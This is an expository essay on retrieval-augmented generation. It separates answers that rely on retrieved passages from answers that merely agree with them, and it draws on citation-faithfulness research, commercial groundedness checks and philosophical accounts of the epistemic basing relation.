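# Distinguishing answers based on retrieved evidence from answers that merely agree with it

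## What separates relying on evidence from agreeing with it?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) places retrieved documents in a language model's input before the model answers a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the default way to adapt a model to material outside its training, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. Many RAG systems attach citations so that readers can check the answers. A citation suggests both that the cited text supports the answer and that the answer came from that text. The first can be true without the second, because a model may produce an answer from facts it absorbed in training while citing a document that merely agrees. Philosophers who study knowledge draw the same distinction for people, who can have excellent evidence for a belief and yet hold it for some other reason.

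Take a simple case. Someone asks a model when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The system finds a passage that gives the year as 1932, and the model answers "1932" with a citation to that passage. The answer is true and the passage backs it up. Several quite different histories could still lie behind it:

- The model took the year from the passage. A model that had never met the bridge in training would have done the same.
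- The model produced the year from its training. The citation came along because the prompt demanded one for every claim, and this passage was the obvious candidate.
- The passage and the training both contributed.
- The model produced the year from its training, then looked for a passage containing "1932" and cited the one it found.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term post-rationalisation for answering from training and then citing a passage that agrees. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can take "Berlin" from a document, or answer from training and then find a document that matches. Both can produce the same output, including the citation. They suspect that the matching is often shallow and based on finding the right word. If so, the model will sometimes cite a document that mentions Berlin's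 night-life but has nothing about capitals, and a careful reader will catch the mistake. But if the cited document does support the answer, the reader will find no error in the citation, even though the model didn't rely on it.

### From question to citation

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the term RAG. Their system had a retriever and a generator. The retriever turned the question into a vector (a list of numbers that stands in for its meaning) and compared it with vectors computed beforehand for 21 million chunks of Wikipedia, each 100 words long. It returned the five or ten chunks that matched best. The generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, received the question joined to a retrieved chunk and wrote an answer. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer $y$ to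 a question $x$ was

$$p(y|x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z|x)\,p(y|x,z)$$

The sum runs over the retrieved passages $z$. The factor $p(z|x)$ is the weight the retriever gives a passage, and $p(y|x,z)$ is the probability the generator gives the answer with that passage in its input. Conditioning on $z$ guarantees only that the generator had the passage available. The generator might have given the answer much the same probability with an irrelevant passage instead, or with none.

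Current systems have more parts but follow a similar order. Before any question arrives, software cuts the documents into chunks and indexes them. When someone asks about the bridge, the retriever searches the index and returns a handful of passages, which the system adds to the model's input alongside the question. The model then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Every token depends on both the input text and the weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The standard design has no explicit switch for choosing between the two, which is a large part of why it is hard to tell from outside whether an answer relies on the passages or merely agrees with them.

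Systems vary most in how they cite. Wallat and colleagues describe some that write the whole answer and then search for supporting documents, and others that give the model documents before it answers but add the citations through a separate search afterwards. In both designs, a separate process produces the citations, so they cannot record how the model wrote the answer. Other systems prompt the model to cite as it writes. These citations may reflect what the model used, but the design does not ensure that they do.

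Anthropic's *Citations* is the developer documentation for a commercial version of this step. The software splits plain-text documents into sentences, and the model returns its answer in blocks, each of which may carry a list of citations that "support the claim". The documentation does not guarantee that the cited sentence caused the claim. It also says that the model receives a document's title but cannot cite it. A model could therefore take a date from the title, and the citation would have to point to a sentence in the body.

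In agentic RAG, a newer arrangement, the model decides whether to retrieve, what to search for and how often, so its training influences the process earlier. Tang and colleagues describe systems that ask the model whether it can already answer the question and retrieve only if it cannot. They also describe a technique in which the model drafts a hypothetical answer and the retriever searches with that draft, on the theory that documents resemble answers more than they resemble questions. If the draft about the bridge contains "1932", the search will tend to favour passages that also contain it. The search would then create some of the agreement between model and passage before the model had processed any retrieved text.

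### What the model could have answered anyway

Parametric memory, or memory for short, is what a model can produce from its trained weights (also called parameters) without any passage. Lewis and colleagues observed it in their first experiments. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy text from passages would have scored zero on these questions. Some of the correct answers may have come from clues in the passages rather than from memory. But *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) also reports that base models (those without further training to follow instructions) frequently gave the correct answer when the documents lacked it, even though they were instructed not to answer in such cases.

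A single phrase can also draw on both a retrieved passage and the model's memory. Lewis and colleagues had a version of their system write quiz clues and measured how much weight each passage received at each word. In a clue about Ernest Hemingway, a passage mentioning *The Sun Also Rises* received heavy weight at the word "Sun". After that word, the weight spread across the passages, suggesting that none of them mattered much any more. The researchers then gave the opening "The Sun" to a generator with no passages, and it completed the title. Apparently the passage determined which book was named, and the model completed the title from memory. A single label, "from the passage" or "from memory", would therefore be hard to interpret for that title.

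In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts drawn from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the source text up to the point where the key name or date would appear, then asked it to continue the text or answer a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since replaced, had stored 95–98% of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, however, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts reliably across different phrasings and in both directions (for example, from the band to the club and from the club to the band).

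So a strong model very probably has the answer to a question about a fact as well documented as the opening of the bridge before retrieval begins. But a model may also store a fact that it can't recall from the question alone. The storage test surrounded the missing fact with its original context, and a retrieved passage often provides the same sort of context, so it might help the model recall the fact. A model that fails on the question alone could therefore still be drawing on memory once it has the passage.

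A question is an agreement case if the model's memory and the passage give the same answer, and a conflict case if they give different answers. Suppose both give 1932, and a typing error then changes the passage to 1923. If the model answered 1923, the obvious source would be the passage, and if it answered 1932, memory. Conflict cases are therefore much easier to study, but a model that follows the passage when it contradicts memory may not use the passage when the two agree. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, gives some support for this concern. In the work it reviews, conflicts often pushed models towards the passage when the task was to verify claims. On common-sense questions, where conflicts were fewer, models relied more on memory. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the number of conflicts may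 not explain the difference.

### Support and reliance

A passage supports an answer when the passage, if true, makes the answer true or likely. Anyone can check this by comparing the two texts, without knowing how the model produced the answer. A model relies on a passage when it produces the answer because of the passage's content. Neither guarantees the other. In post-rationalisation, the passage supports the answer, but the model didn't rely on it. A model can also rely on a passage that doesn't support its answer. For example, a passage might give 1923 as the year construction of a bridge began and 1932 as the year it opened. A model asked when the bridge opened might take 1923 from the passage, even though the passage contradicts that answer.

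Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguished two research fields that both used the word "attribution". Corroborative attribution finds a source that supports an output, while contributive attribution finds a source that influenced the model to produce it. In the work they survey, the contributive source is normally a piece of training data. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, apply the distinction to retrieved passages and ask about an answer's provenance, meaning its actual source. In their experiments, the larger models cited about as readily when answering from memory as when answering from the passages, so the presence of a citation is very weak evidence of provenance.

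A model may have learned a fact in training from the same article it now cites. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia for their facts partly because developers are likely to favour it as training material, and RAG systems often retrieve from it as well. This overlap can make it harder to tell whether an answer relies on the retrieved article or merely agrees with it. Reliance here means using the copy in the current input. That copy may contain information the model's weights lack, such as a correction an editor made yesterday.

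A reader who just wants the bridge's date can open the cited passage, find 1932 there, and confirm the year, however the model arrived at it. Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage which agrees with a claim it did not produce has no confirmatory power, but that seems too strong in this case. The reader still cannot treat the correct citation as a sign that the system follows its documents. The next question may concern a fact that has changed since training, or a company's own records. A system that answers from memory and finds citations afterwards will go wrong on such questions in ways that its record on bridges would not predict.

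### Having a reason and believing for it

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justification, have a standard way of drawing this distinction for people. Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* describes two students, Anna and Barry, who have both done exceptionally well in their papers and exams for a course and believe they will get an A. Anna believes this because of her results, while Barry believes it because he hopes it is true. They have the same belief and equally good evidence, yet Anna's belief seems better.

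The usual explanation separates two kinds of justification. A person has propositional justification for a belief when they have good reason for it, whether or not that reason plays any part in their believing it. Doxastic justification also requires that they hold the belief for that reason. Anna has both kinds, while Barry has only propositional justification. *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?* (Moore, 2023) illustrates the difference with two jurors who hear the same strong evidence that a defendant is innocent. One is convinced by it. The other stays undecided until he reads in his horoscope that he should see the best in people. His belief is also true, and he has good reasons for it, but he doesn't hold it for those reasons.

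Anna's belief has a relation to her results that Barry's lacks, called the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as the relation between a belief and a reason for which the person holds it. The reason can be a bad one. In *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of the literature, one character expects to meet an old friend again because he read it in a fortune cookie. His belief is still based on that reason, even though the reason is terrible. Another character has a brain lesion that gives her groundless beliefs. The lesion explains why she has these beliefs, but it is not her reason for holding them.

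In RAG, a supporting passage in the input is something like the evidence both students have, and reliance is something like Anna's use of it. The parallel is close but not exact, because Barry's hope is a bad guide to his grade, whereas a model's memory of 1932 is a decent guide to when the bridge opened. A model that post-rationalises is more like a student who learned the date years ago and cites this term's textbook for it. The student may be justified in giving that date, even though it didn't come from the cited textbook.

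Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a belief to be based on a reason. On causal accounts, the reason must cause or sustain the belief in the right way. On counterfactual accounts, a belief can also be based on a reason that did not cause it but would have if the actual causes had been absent. On doxastic accounts, it depends on whether the person believes that the reason is a good one for holding the belief.

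These theories are about believers, and Moore insists that basing can only hold between mental states. Whether language models have mental states is unsettled. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) finds it plausible that they have degrees of confidence but judges the evidence inconclusive. An answer can still be "based on" a passage in a weaker sense, which concerns how the model produced the answer and does not assume that the model believes it.

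## What do groundedness scores measure?

Groundedness scores measure whether passages support an answer, which a person or a program judges by comparing the two. Companies that sell these scores often describe them in words that suggest the model relied on the passages, such as whether an answer is "based on" its sources. But the comparison uses no information about how the model arrived at the answer.

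### The "according to" test

Much of this work goes back to *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a criterion called Attributable to Identified Sources. In their Stanford lecture *Grounding*, Datta, Mitchell and Taly (2023) say that a text y is attributable to a set of evidence A if a human reader would affirm "According to A, y".

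The text has to make sense on its own before anyone can apply the test. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about George Harrison's first solo album with "he was 25 years old". Rashkin and colleagues expand this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A paragraph giving his date of birth and the album's release date supports that sentence, although the reader has to work out the age. Some cases also need background knowledge. Three films' running times support a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that those films make up the trilogy.

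Their human raters worked in two stages. They first saw the output without the source and judged whether they could understand it, because a rater who has the source may use it to make sense of an unclear sentence. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported all of the information in the output. One unsupported detail failed the whole output. The researchers deliberately did not ask raters to judge whether the source was accurate, so if a passage wrongly gives 1923 as the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, the answer "1923" passes.

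Rashkin and colleagues define attribution as the accurate *use* of source documents, which seems to refer to how an answer was produced. Their raters, however, saw only the output, the source and any earlier conversation.

### One claim through an entailment check

Human rating is slow, so most systems use a classifier trained for natural language inference (NLI). The classifier estimates whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. In the lecture's example, "the turtle moved" entails "one animal moved" and contradicts "no animal moved".

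Suppose a system has retrieved two passages about the bridge and has answered: "Here is what I found. It opened in 1932. It is the most photographed bridge in Australia." The procedure that Datta and colleagues describe would run as follows, with scores invented for illustration:

1. The program splits the answer into sentences and drops "Here is what I found", which needs no evidence.
2. It rewrites "It opened in 1932" as "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932", so that the sentence stands alone.
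3. It pairs this sentence with each passage. The first passage reads "Construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge began in 1923, and the bridge opened in March 1932", and the classifier gives an entailment score of 0.95. The second describes the railway across the bridge and scores 0.10.
4. It combines the two scores. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of sentence $i$ against passage $j$, the sentence's grounding score is

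$$s_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - s_{ij})$$

The sentence about 1932 gets $1 - 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.955$. If the sentence about photographs scores 0.05 against each passage, it gets about 0.10. The whole answer gets the average, about 0.53.

The formula in the last step treats every passage as a separate chance of support. One passage that scores 0.5 gives a sentence a score of 0.5, but two copies of the same passage give it 0.75, even though the second copy adds no evidence.

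Classifiers also make mistakes. They may mark a sentence as unsupported when it combines claims from different passages, because no single passage entails the whole sentence. They are also less reliable on long passages. They may mark a sentence such as "This number is available 24/7" as supported because it appears word for word in a source, even if the source is referring to a different telephone number.

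When an answer has citations, researchers often report two more scores from a benchmark called ALCE. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) describes citation recall as the percentage of sentences that their cited passages entail, and citation precision as the percentage of citations that help support their sentence. If half the sentences in an answer lack adequate citations, recall is 50%. Adding irrelevant citations to well-supported sentences lowers precision.

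Citation precision is harder to score than recall. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence with two claims and two citations. The first cited passage supports the whole sentence, while the second supports only the second claim. ALCE counts the citation to the second passage as redundant, though a reader might reasonably want it. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), which introduced ALCE, compared its automatic judgments with human ones. They matched 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Human raters accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE flagged as irrelevant. These disagreements arose largely because ALCE's classifier could not recognise partial support.

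A program can identify a redundant citation by checking whether the other citations support the sentence on their own. This doesn't test whether the model needed the cited passage, because the program only removes the passage from the comparison after the model has written its answer, and doesn't run the model again without it.

### When another model gives the grade

A developer can ask a general language model to grade the answer instead of using a classifier. In Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)*, the model receives the question, the retrieved context and the answer, and returns a score from 1 to 5 with a reason. By default, a score of 3 or more passes. In Microsoft's example, the context states that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, the answer gives Warsaw, and the model scores it 5. Nearly any current model could have named Warsaw without the context,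 so the answer very likely agrees with the context without being based on it.

A language model judging groundedness can also draw on knowledge from outside the evidence. In *INTEGROUND*, Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) took claims that need several pieces of evidence and removed one or more. On a set of science facts, GPT-4o correctly rejected the incomplete evidence only 34% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, while an NLI classifier did so 84% of the time. The researchers conclude that the language models filled the gaps from their own knowledge.

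These were 2024 models, and some of the missing premises were trivial, such as the northern hemisphere being a hemisphere of the earth. Many people would have filled those gaps too. The classifier's strictness also led it to reject complete evidence. On claims from Wikipedia, it accepted such evidence only 46% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. Still, the result suggests that, on the bridge question, a judge that already has 1932 in memory may accept a passage that never gives the date. Its score would then not reliably measure even support.

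### What "groundedness" means in products

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that scores, from 0 to 1, how much an answer "agrees with the given facts". The "facts" are whatever reference texts the customer supplies. The service treats each sentence as one claim, which the texts must entail in full. For example, "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation from a text about *Titanic* that names Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio. An answer that combines this sentence with a correct one about the director scores 0.54.

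The service accepts any text, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Someone who had never seen the reference texts could write "Titanic was directed by James Cameron" from memory and receive the same 0.99 as a model that had copied it from them. One sample result in the documentation also appears to cite the wrong text. For the claim that the film came out in 1997, it cites a text that doesn't mention 1997, although another supplied text does.

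Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* makes a stronger claim, that the service helps ensure responses are "based on" the customer's source material. But a request to the service contains only the text, the sources, a few settings and, for question answering, the question. Microsoft describes the underlying detector as a language model tuned for NLI, which labels each claim as entailed, refuted or neutral.

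An optional feature rewrites text that fails the groundedness check. Given "The Battle of Hastings occurred in 1065" and a source with the date 1066, it returns the sentence with 1066. The correction software took the new date from the source. The corrected sentence would look the same even if the model that wrote the original had ignored the source completely.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses similar language. In its *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, an answer that gives London as the capital of Japan fails because it "does not use the grounding source correctly". But customers can also submit a source, a question and a finished answer without running a model. The service can then detect that the answer disagrees with the source, but not whether anyone used the source to write the answer.

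### Why both histories get the same mark

Suppose one system relies on the passage about the bridge, while another post-rationalises, answering from memory and then citing the same passage. Both write "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932". Each of these methods computes a function $g(q, P, y)$ of the question $q$, the passages $P$ and the answer $y$. These inputs are the same for both systems, so the scores are too, apart from any randomness in the judge. Even a perfect classifier could not distinguish the two systems, because its input does not include how each one produced its answer.

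Worledge and colleagues distinguish between corroborative and contributive attribution. Their corroborative evaluator returns 1 if a source corroborates a piece of output and 0 otherwise. They point out that if a different model produced the same output, the same sources would still corroborate it.

The contributive evaluator that Worledge and colleagues define compares a particular model with a version trained without the source. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A document contributed to that answer if the version trained without it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", because the original answer does not follow from this one, but on this measure it did not contribute if that version answers "3,475,000 meters", because the content is unchanged. For retrieved passages, Worledge and colleagues suggest a comparison that needs less computation, with what the model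 would have produced without the passage in its input. That requires another run of the model, and no groundedness score includes one. Citation faithfulness, as Wallat and colleagues define it, requires both support and a causal contribution.

A score can still be useful evidence about reliance when combined with other knowledge. If a model correctly gives a figure from a private report written last week, it almost certainly got the figure from the passage, because it could hardly have learned it elsewhere. This inference depends on knowing what was in the model's memory, which the score doesn't measure.

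### The case that support is enough

Perhaps none of this should worry a reader, who can confirm the bridge's date from the cited passage whether the model took the date from that passage or from its training data.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, make a more general argument of this kind. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. An appeals judge in an American federal court reviews the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion. If those reasons are sound, it doesn't matter whether the trial judge, a former prosecutor, was moved by sympathy for the police. They think we should treat AI systems the same way. We often cannot find out what led a complex model to its decision, and attempts to reconstruct this afterwards tend to produce rationalisations, but we can still ask whether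 good reasons support the decision. Their example of trust without understanding is paracetamol, which doctors have relied on for decades without fully knowing how it works.

In RAG, the passage corresponds to the normative reason, and how the model reached 1932 corresponds to the trial judge's private motive. A groundedness score would then measure what matters, however the model reached its answer. The argument mainly concerns decisions such as who should receive a donated kidney, where the central question is whether the outcome is fair. A date isn't fair or unfair, but the argument still applies quite well to a reader who checks every passage.

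It works less well for a reader who trusts the system without checking. Babic and colleagues say that people can trust a model if it is both reliable and justifiable, and where answers come from affects how reliable they will be. They also accept that people may lose trust in an algorithm when they learn that its process is unreliable, and, in a footnote, that evidence of a bribe would matter to the appeals judge. A bribe does not make the reasons in the opinion any worse, but among other things it gives people grounds to doubt the bribed judge's other decisions. Post-rationalisation also gives them grounds, though much weaker ones, to doubt a system's other answers.

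### When the source is wrong, changed or withdrawn

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers questions about refunds. The shop has allowed 30 days for years, and the model, which learned this in training, cites the policy page correctly every time. Then the shop changes the period to 14 days. If the chatbot was relying on the page, updating the page is enough to correct its answers. If it was answering from memory, it may keep telling customers they have 30 days, and nobody could have predicted this from its perfect record.

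The same is true when a source is withdrawn. If a hospital removes a retracted study from its document collection, a model that relied on the study loses its source, but a model that learned the same claim in training can keep repeating it. Worledge and colleagues similarly argue that corroborating sources may show that an answer is false but do little to explain why the model gave it or how to fix it.

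A model that relies on a retrieved passage also repeats the passage's typing errors, so reliance is not always safer. An operator who knows whether the model bases its answers on the passage can predict whether it will repeat those errors.

Groundedness scores can catch many outdated answers if the shop scores every answer. Once the policy page has changed, "30 days" no longer agrees with it, and a good entailment check will flag the answer. But the check works only after the chatbot has produced the wrong answer, and only if retrieval returns the new page and not an old copy. An operator deciding whether to install the chatbot needs to know how it will behave after a change, and scores from before the change don't measure that.

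### How many sources does the reader have?

Provenance can matter even to a reader who checks the passage today, because it affects how much an agreement between model and passage is worth. Suppose the bridge opened in either 1932 or 1923, and the reader initially considers the two equally likely. Passages of this kind are right 90% of the time, and the model's memory is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake in one makes a mistake in the other no more likely. If both give 1932, Bayes' theorem gives

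$$P(1932 \mid \text{both give 1932}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx 0.97$$

The same calculation is easier in odds. The passage favours 1932 by 9 to 1 and the memory favours it by 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 9 × 4, or 36 to 1.

If the model copied its answer from the passage, however, the answer adds no evidence. The model would have repeated whatever year the passage gave, so the reader has only one source, and the chance of error is 10% instead of 2.7%. The reader sees the same sentence and citation in both cases.

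Oddly, the post-rationalised answer is more likely to be correct here. Contrary to the view of Abbas and colleagues, the passage confirms the answer because the model did not get the answer from it. That holds only if the system would have shown the reader the passage whether or not it agreed with the answer. Datta and colleagues warn about confirmation bias when a system retrieves evidence for a claim it has already written. In the worst case, the document collection contains both dates, and the system always finds a passage that matches the model's memory. A match is then no evidence that the answer is correct, so the reader can be only 80% confident in it, as with the model's memory alone.

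| How the answer and citation arose | Chance that 1932 is right |
| --- | --- |
| The model copied the year from the passage | 90% |
| Independent memory gave the year, and a passage retrieved without regard to it agreed | 97% |
| Memory gave the year, and the system would have found a match for either year | 80% |

The 97% also assumes that the model's memory is independent of the passage. If the model learned the date from the same page during training, its memory contains the page's mistakes too, so the reader has only one source and the probability falls back to 90%. If there is an even chance that the memory merely repeats the page, and otherwise it is independent and right 80% of the time, agreement gives about 93%. Separate pages can also share mistakes. Since construction of the bridge began in 1923, two writers could easily make the same error without copying each other.

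This kind of overlap appears to be common. Stolfo (2024), in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*, used an entailment classifier to compare generated sentences with both the retrieved passages and the model's training data. For Pythia 12B, a fairly small model with public training data, about 44% of sentences were supported by at least one of the two, and roughly a quarter of all sentences were supported by both. Stolfo attributes this to overlapping documents or to common knowledge found in both. The search covered only the five training documents closest to each sentence, so it may well have missed some overlap. For the Falcon models, Stolfo searched a similar public collection instead of the actual training data. Readers of a commercial system's answers usually can't run even this approximate check, so they can't tell whether the model's agreement with a page comes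 from a second source or from the same one.

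## Is it enough that the evidence caused the answer?

A groundedness score doesn't measure how the model produced its answer. An obvious remedy is to add a causal requirement, so that an answer counts as based on a passage if the passage both supports it and helped cause it. Many philosophers give a similar account of how people's beliefs are based on reasons. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, calls a causal analysis the standard view, although Keith Lehrer's example of a superstitious lawyer has convinced some philosophers that a reason need not cause the belief based on it.

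In *Believing For a Reason*, Turri defends the causal view on the ground that reasons make a difference. Suppose we think a juror believes the defendant is guilty because of an eyewitness's testimony, and then learn that the testimony made no difference to whether, or how strongly, she believes it. We would conclude that the testimony wasn't her reason. But a reason can also affect a belief in a way unrelated to its being evidence, and a retrieved passage can affect an answer in the same way.

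### Starting a belief and sustaining it

In one causal account, from 1989, Paul Moser defines a person's belief that P as based on a reason Q when their believing Q and their associating P with Q causally sustain that belief in a "nondeviant manner." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a sustaining cause to a rope that holds up a hanging plant. The rope keeps the plant in place, whoever hung it there.

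To associate P with Q, a person must at some time have been directly aware, though not necessarily in words, that Q supports P. That awareness must also have made them disposed to think of Q when they attend only to their evidence for P. Korcz thinks this requirement is too strict. Someone who reads in an astronomy textbook that the sun has spots may realise only later that their belief was also based on the textbook's reliability. Korcz also imagines a bar that exposes its patrons to subliminal messages about hot pretzels. The patrons come to believe that the bar sells pretzels, plausibly on the basis of messages they never noticed.

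Moser's definition concerns what sustains a belief, which may differ from what started it. A person might first believe a restaurant is good because of a rumour and go on believing it because of the meals they have eaten there. *Epistemic Reasons II* rejects the view that the original cause is always the basis, because people can gain new bases for a belief and lose old ones.

The distinction between what starts an answer and what sustains it applies to RAG, even though a model answers in seconds, because some systems draft an answer before they retrieve anything. Suppose a model drafts "1932" from memory as the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, retrieves a page about the bridge, and keeps the draft only because the page agrees. Memory started this answer and the page helps to sustain it, so on Moser's kind of account the final answer can be based partly on the page. A second model that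 would keep "1932" whatever the page said is post-rationalising. Both models drafted the answer before retrieving the page, so the order of events doesn't settle whether an answer relies on a source.

### Sylvia and the spilled tea

The best-known problem for causal accounts comes from Alvin Plantinga. He imagines suddenly seeing Sylvia and believing that he sees her. This belief rattles him, so he drops his tea, which scalds his leg, and he comes to believe that his leg hurts. The belief about Sylvia helped cause the belief about his leg, but he doesn't base the second belief on the first. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which a reason causes a belief in a way that doesn't make it the person's reason for holding that belief.

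Seeing Sylvia is no evidence of a sore leg, so requiring the evidence to support the belief as well as cause it would rule out this example. That requirement would not rule out an example in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation* (McCain, 2011), where Sally has good reasons for a belief. Those reasons make her think about how much she likes butterflies, and that thought makes her form the belief. Her reasons support and cause the belief, but she doesn't believe it for those reasons.

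Moser's definition excludes such cases with the word "nondeviant". McCain objects that adding this word acknowledges the problem without explaining what makes a causal chain deviant.

### McCain's three conditions

McCain borrows a theory of causation from the philosopher James Woodward. Roughly, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y, at least in some circumstances. An intervention sets the value of X and affects Y only through X, like a perfect experiment.

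McCain illustrates the theory with a fire. An agent plants an incendiary device in a room full of oxygen, and the device fails. By coincidence, faulty wiring short-circuits and makes a spark, which starts a fire anyway. On McCain's account, a person's belief is based on a set of reasons that support it if the reasons meet three conditions:

1. **Each reason is a direct cause of the belief.** Some intervention on the reason would change the belief while all the other variables stay fixed. The short circuit is not a direct cause of the fire, because it could start one only by making a spark. Once we fix whether there is a spark, changing the wiring changes nothing.
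2. **Each reason is an actual cause of the belief.** Here we fix the causes that lie off the path from the reason to the belief, at values that leave the belief as it is, and check whether changing the reason would change the belief. This excludes the incendiary device. It could have started a fire in a room with no spark, so it counts as a direct cause, but it did not cause this fire.
3. **The reasons are together strong enough.** If we removed every other direct cause and kept the reasons, the person would still hold the belief. McCain's example is someone with good evidence for something she also badly wants to be true. Her belief is based on the evidence only if the evidence would have been enough without the wish.

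These conditions give the right result in the Sylvia case. If we hold the scald constant, whether Plantinga believes he sees her makes no difference to his belief about his leg. Sally's reasons also fail the conditions, because they work only through the thought of butterflies.

McCain would say that Sally's belief was still based on her reasons if they caused it through a strange neural pathway, with no other mental state along the way. His variables are mostly mental states, so an unusual path through the brain doesn't make a cause indirect.

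Flowerree, in *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation*, doubts that evidence can ever be a direct cause of belief. For example, evidence of rain makes it seem to someone that it is raining, and a disposition to believe what seems true then produces the belief. If we hold the seeming and the disposition fixed, changing the evidence doesn't change the belief. McCain could leave the seeming out of his list of variables, but he wants that list to include states that can justify a belief, and a seeming looks like one.

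The difficulty is worse for language models. A passage affects an answer through a long series of internal calculations, and if we hold the last one fixed, no passage is ever a direct cause. We therefore have to choose which steps to hold fixed, but there is no agreed list of a model's mental states to guide the choice.

### An agent that answers from its own summary

McCain himself discusses one awkward result of requiring direct causation. Sally believes p and that p implies q, so she infers q. She also believes that q implies t, so she infers t. Her belief in p affects her belief in t only through her belief in q, so it is not a direct cause. On this view, her belief in t is based on q, and her belief in q is based on p, but her belief in t is not based on p, so basing is not transitive. Yet many people would naturally include p among her reasons for believing t.

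McCain replies that the belief in t still depends on p, although it is not based on p. The belief in t is justified only if q is justified, and q is justified only if Sally bases it on her reasons for it, which include p.

Some agents work in the same two steps. Suppose an agent reads forty pages about Australian bridges, writes a summary, drops the pages from its input, and answers from the summary with a citation to one of the pages. If we keep the summary the same, changing the cited page doesn't affect the answer. On McCain's account, the answer is based on the summary, not on the cited page.

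That directs attention to the two places where things can go wrong, though it sounds harsh on an agent that did everything right. The page may never have given the opening date, and the model may have added "1932" to the summary from memory. The answer would then follow from the summary but not be based on the cited page. Flowerree gives a similar example about a person. Lightning makes a lottery ticket appear at Ann's feet, and also gives her the belief that the ticket is there and the belief that, if it is, someone has rigged the lottery in her favour. She validly infers that the lottery is rigged, but from beliefs that have no proper basis.

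Flowerree argues that the obvious repair, requiring a good basis at every step, leads to a regress, since every belief would need to rest on another well-based belief. In RAG the regress can stop at the retrieved page. Whether the page is right matters a great deal to the reader, but it is a separate question from whether the answer came from it.

A looser reading of directness would also help the agent. Syndicate's *A Theory of Evidence and Well-Founded Belief*, which introduces a symposium on McCain's later book, describes a direct cause as one that avoids detours through "evidentially irrelevant mental states". Butterflies are irrelevant to Sally's belief, but an accurate summary is highly relevant to an answer, so on this reading the page could count as the basis. McCain's treatment of Sally's two inferences makes clear that he doesn't read directness this way, though, and the same introduction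 goes on to rule out any intermediate mental state.

### Turri and the burning microwave

Turri's repair is to ask whether the causing *manifests* one of the believer's cognitive traits, however many steps it takes. In one of his examples, a microwave oven heats a cup of water until it boils. In another, the microwaves set fire to a badly insulated wire, the oven burns, and the fire boils the water. Both ovens cause the water to boil, but only the first outcome manifests the oven's power to boil water. Turri doesn't define manifestation any further, because he thinks we understand it well enough from everyday cases.

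According to Turri, R is among a person's reasons for a belief if and only if R's causing the belief manifests at least some of the person's cognitive traits. A cognitive trait is a disposition or habit of forming or sustaining beliefs in certain circumstances, such as trusting what other people say or, for a carpenter, judging the angle of a nail by feel. Bad habits also count, including common fallacies.

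One step in Plantinga's story does manifest a trait, since people in pain habitually believe that they are in pain. Turri replies that the whole connection, from the belief about Sylvia to the belief about the leg, must manifest a trait. Plantinga has no habit of treating Sylvia's presence as a sign that his leg hurts.

Requiring direct causation doesn't exclude every deviant case. In Turri's example, Wilt believes that his lettuce has wilted, and a neural malfunction makes this belief cause another, that the Patriots will win twelve games, with no mental state in between. McCain's first two conditions, which are his account of basing in general, seem to imply that Wilt bases his football prediction on his belief about the lettuce. Turri can exclude this case by saying that a random quirk isn't a trait. For the same reason, he would probably reject the strange neural pathway that McCain accepts.

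*Epistemic Reasons II* raises a problem for this view. Suppose a thought regularly triggers a belief in someone who is convinced the two are unconnected. The habit may be a stable part of her flawed character, but it is hard to accept that the thought is her reason for the belief. Mixed theories such as Ye's and Korcz's would add that, for the thought to be her reason, she must consider it a good one.

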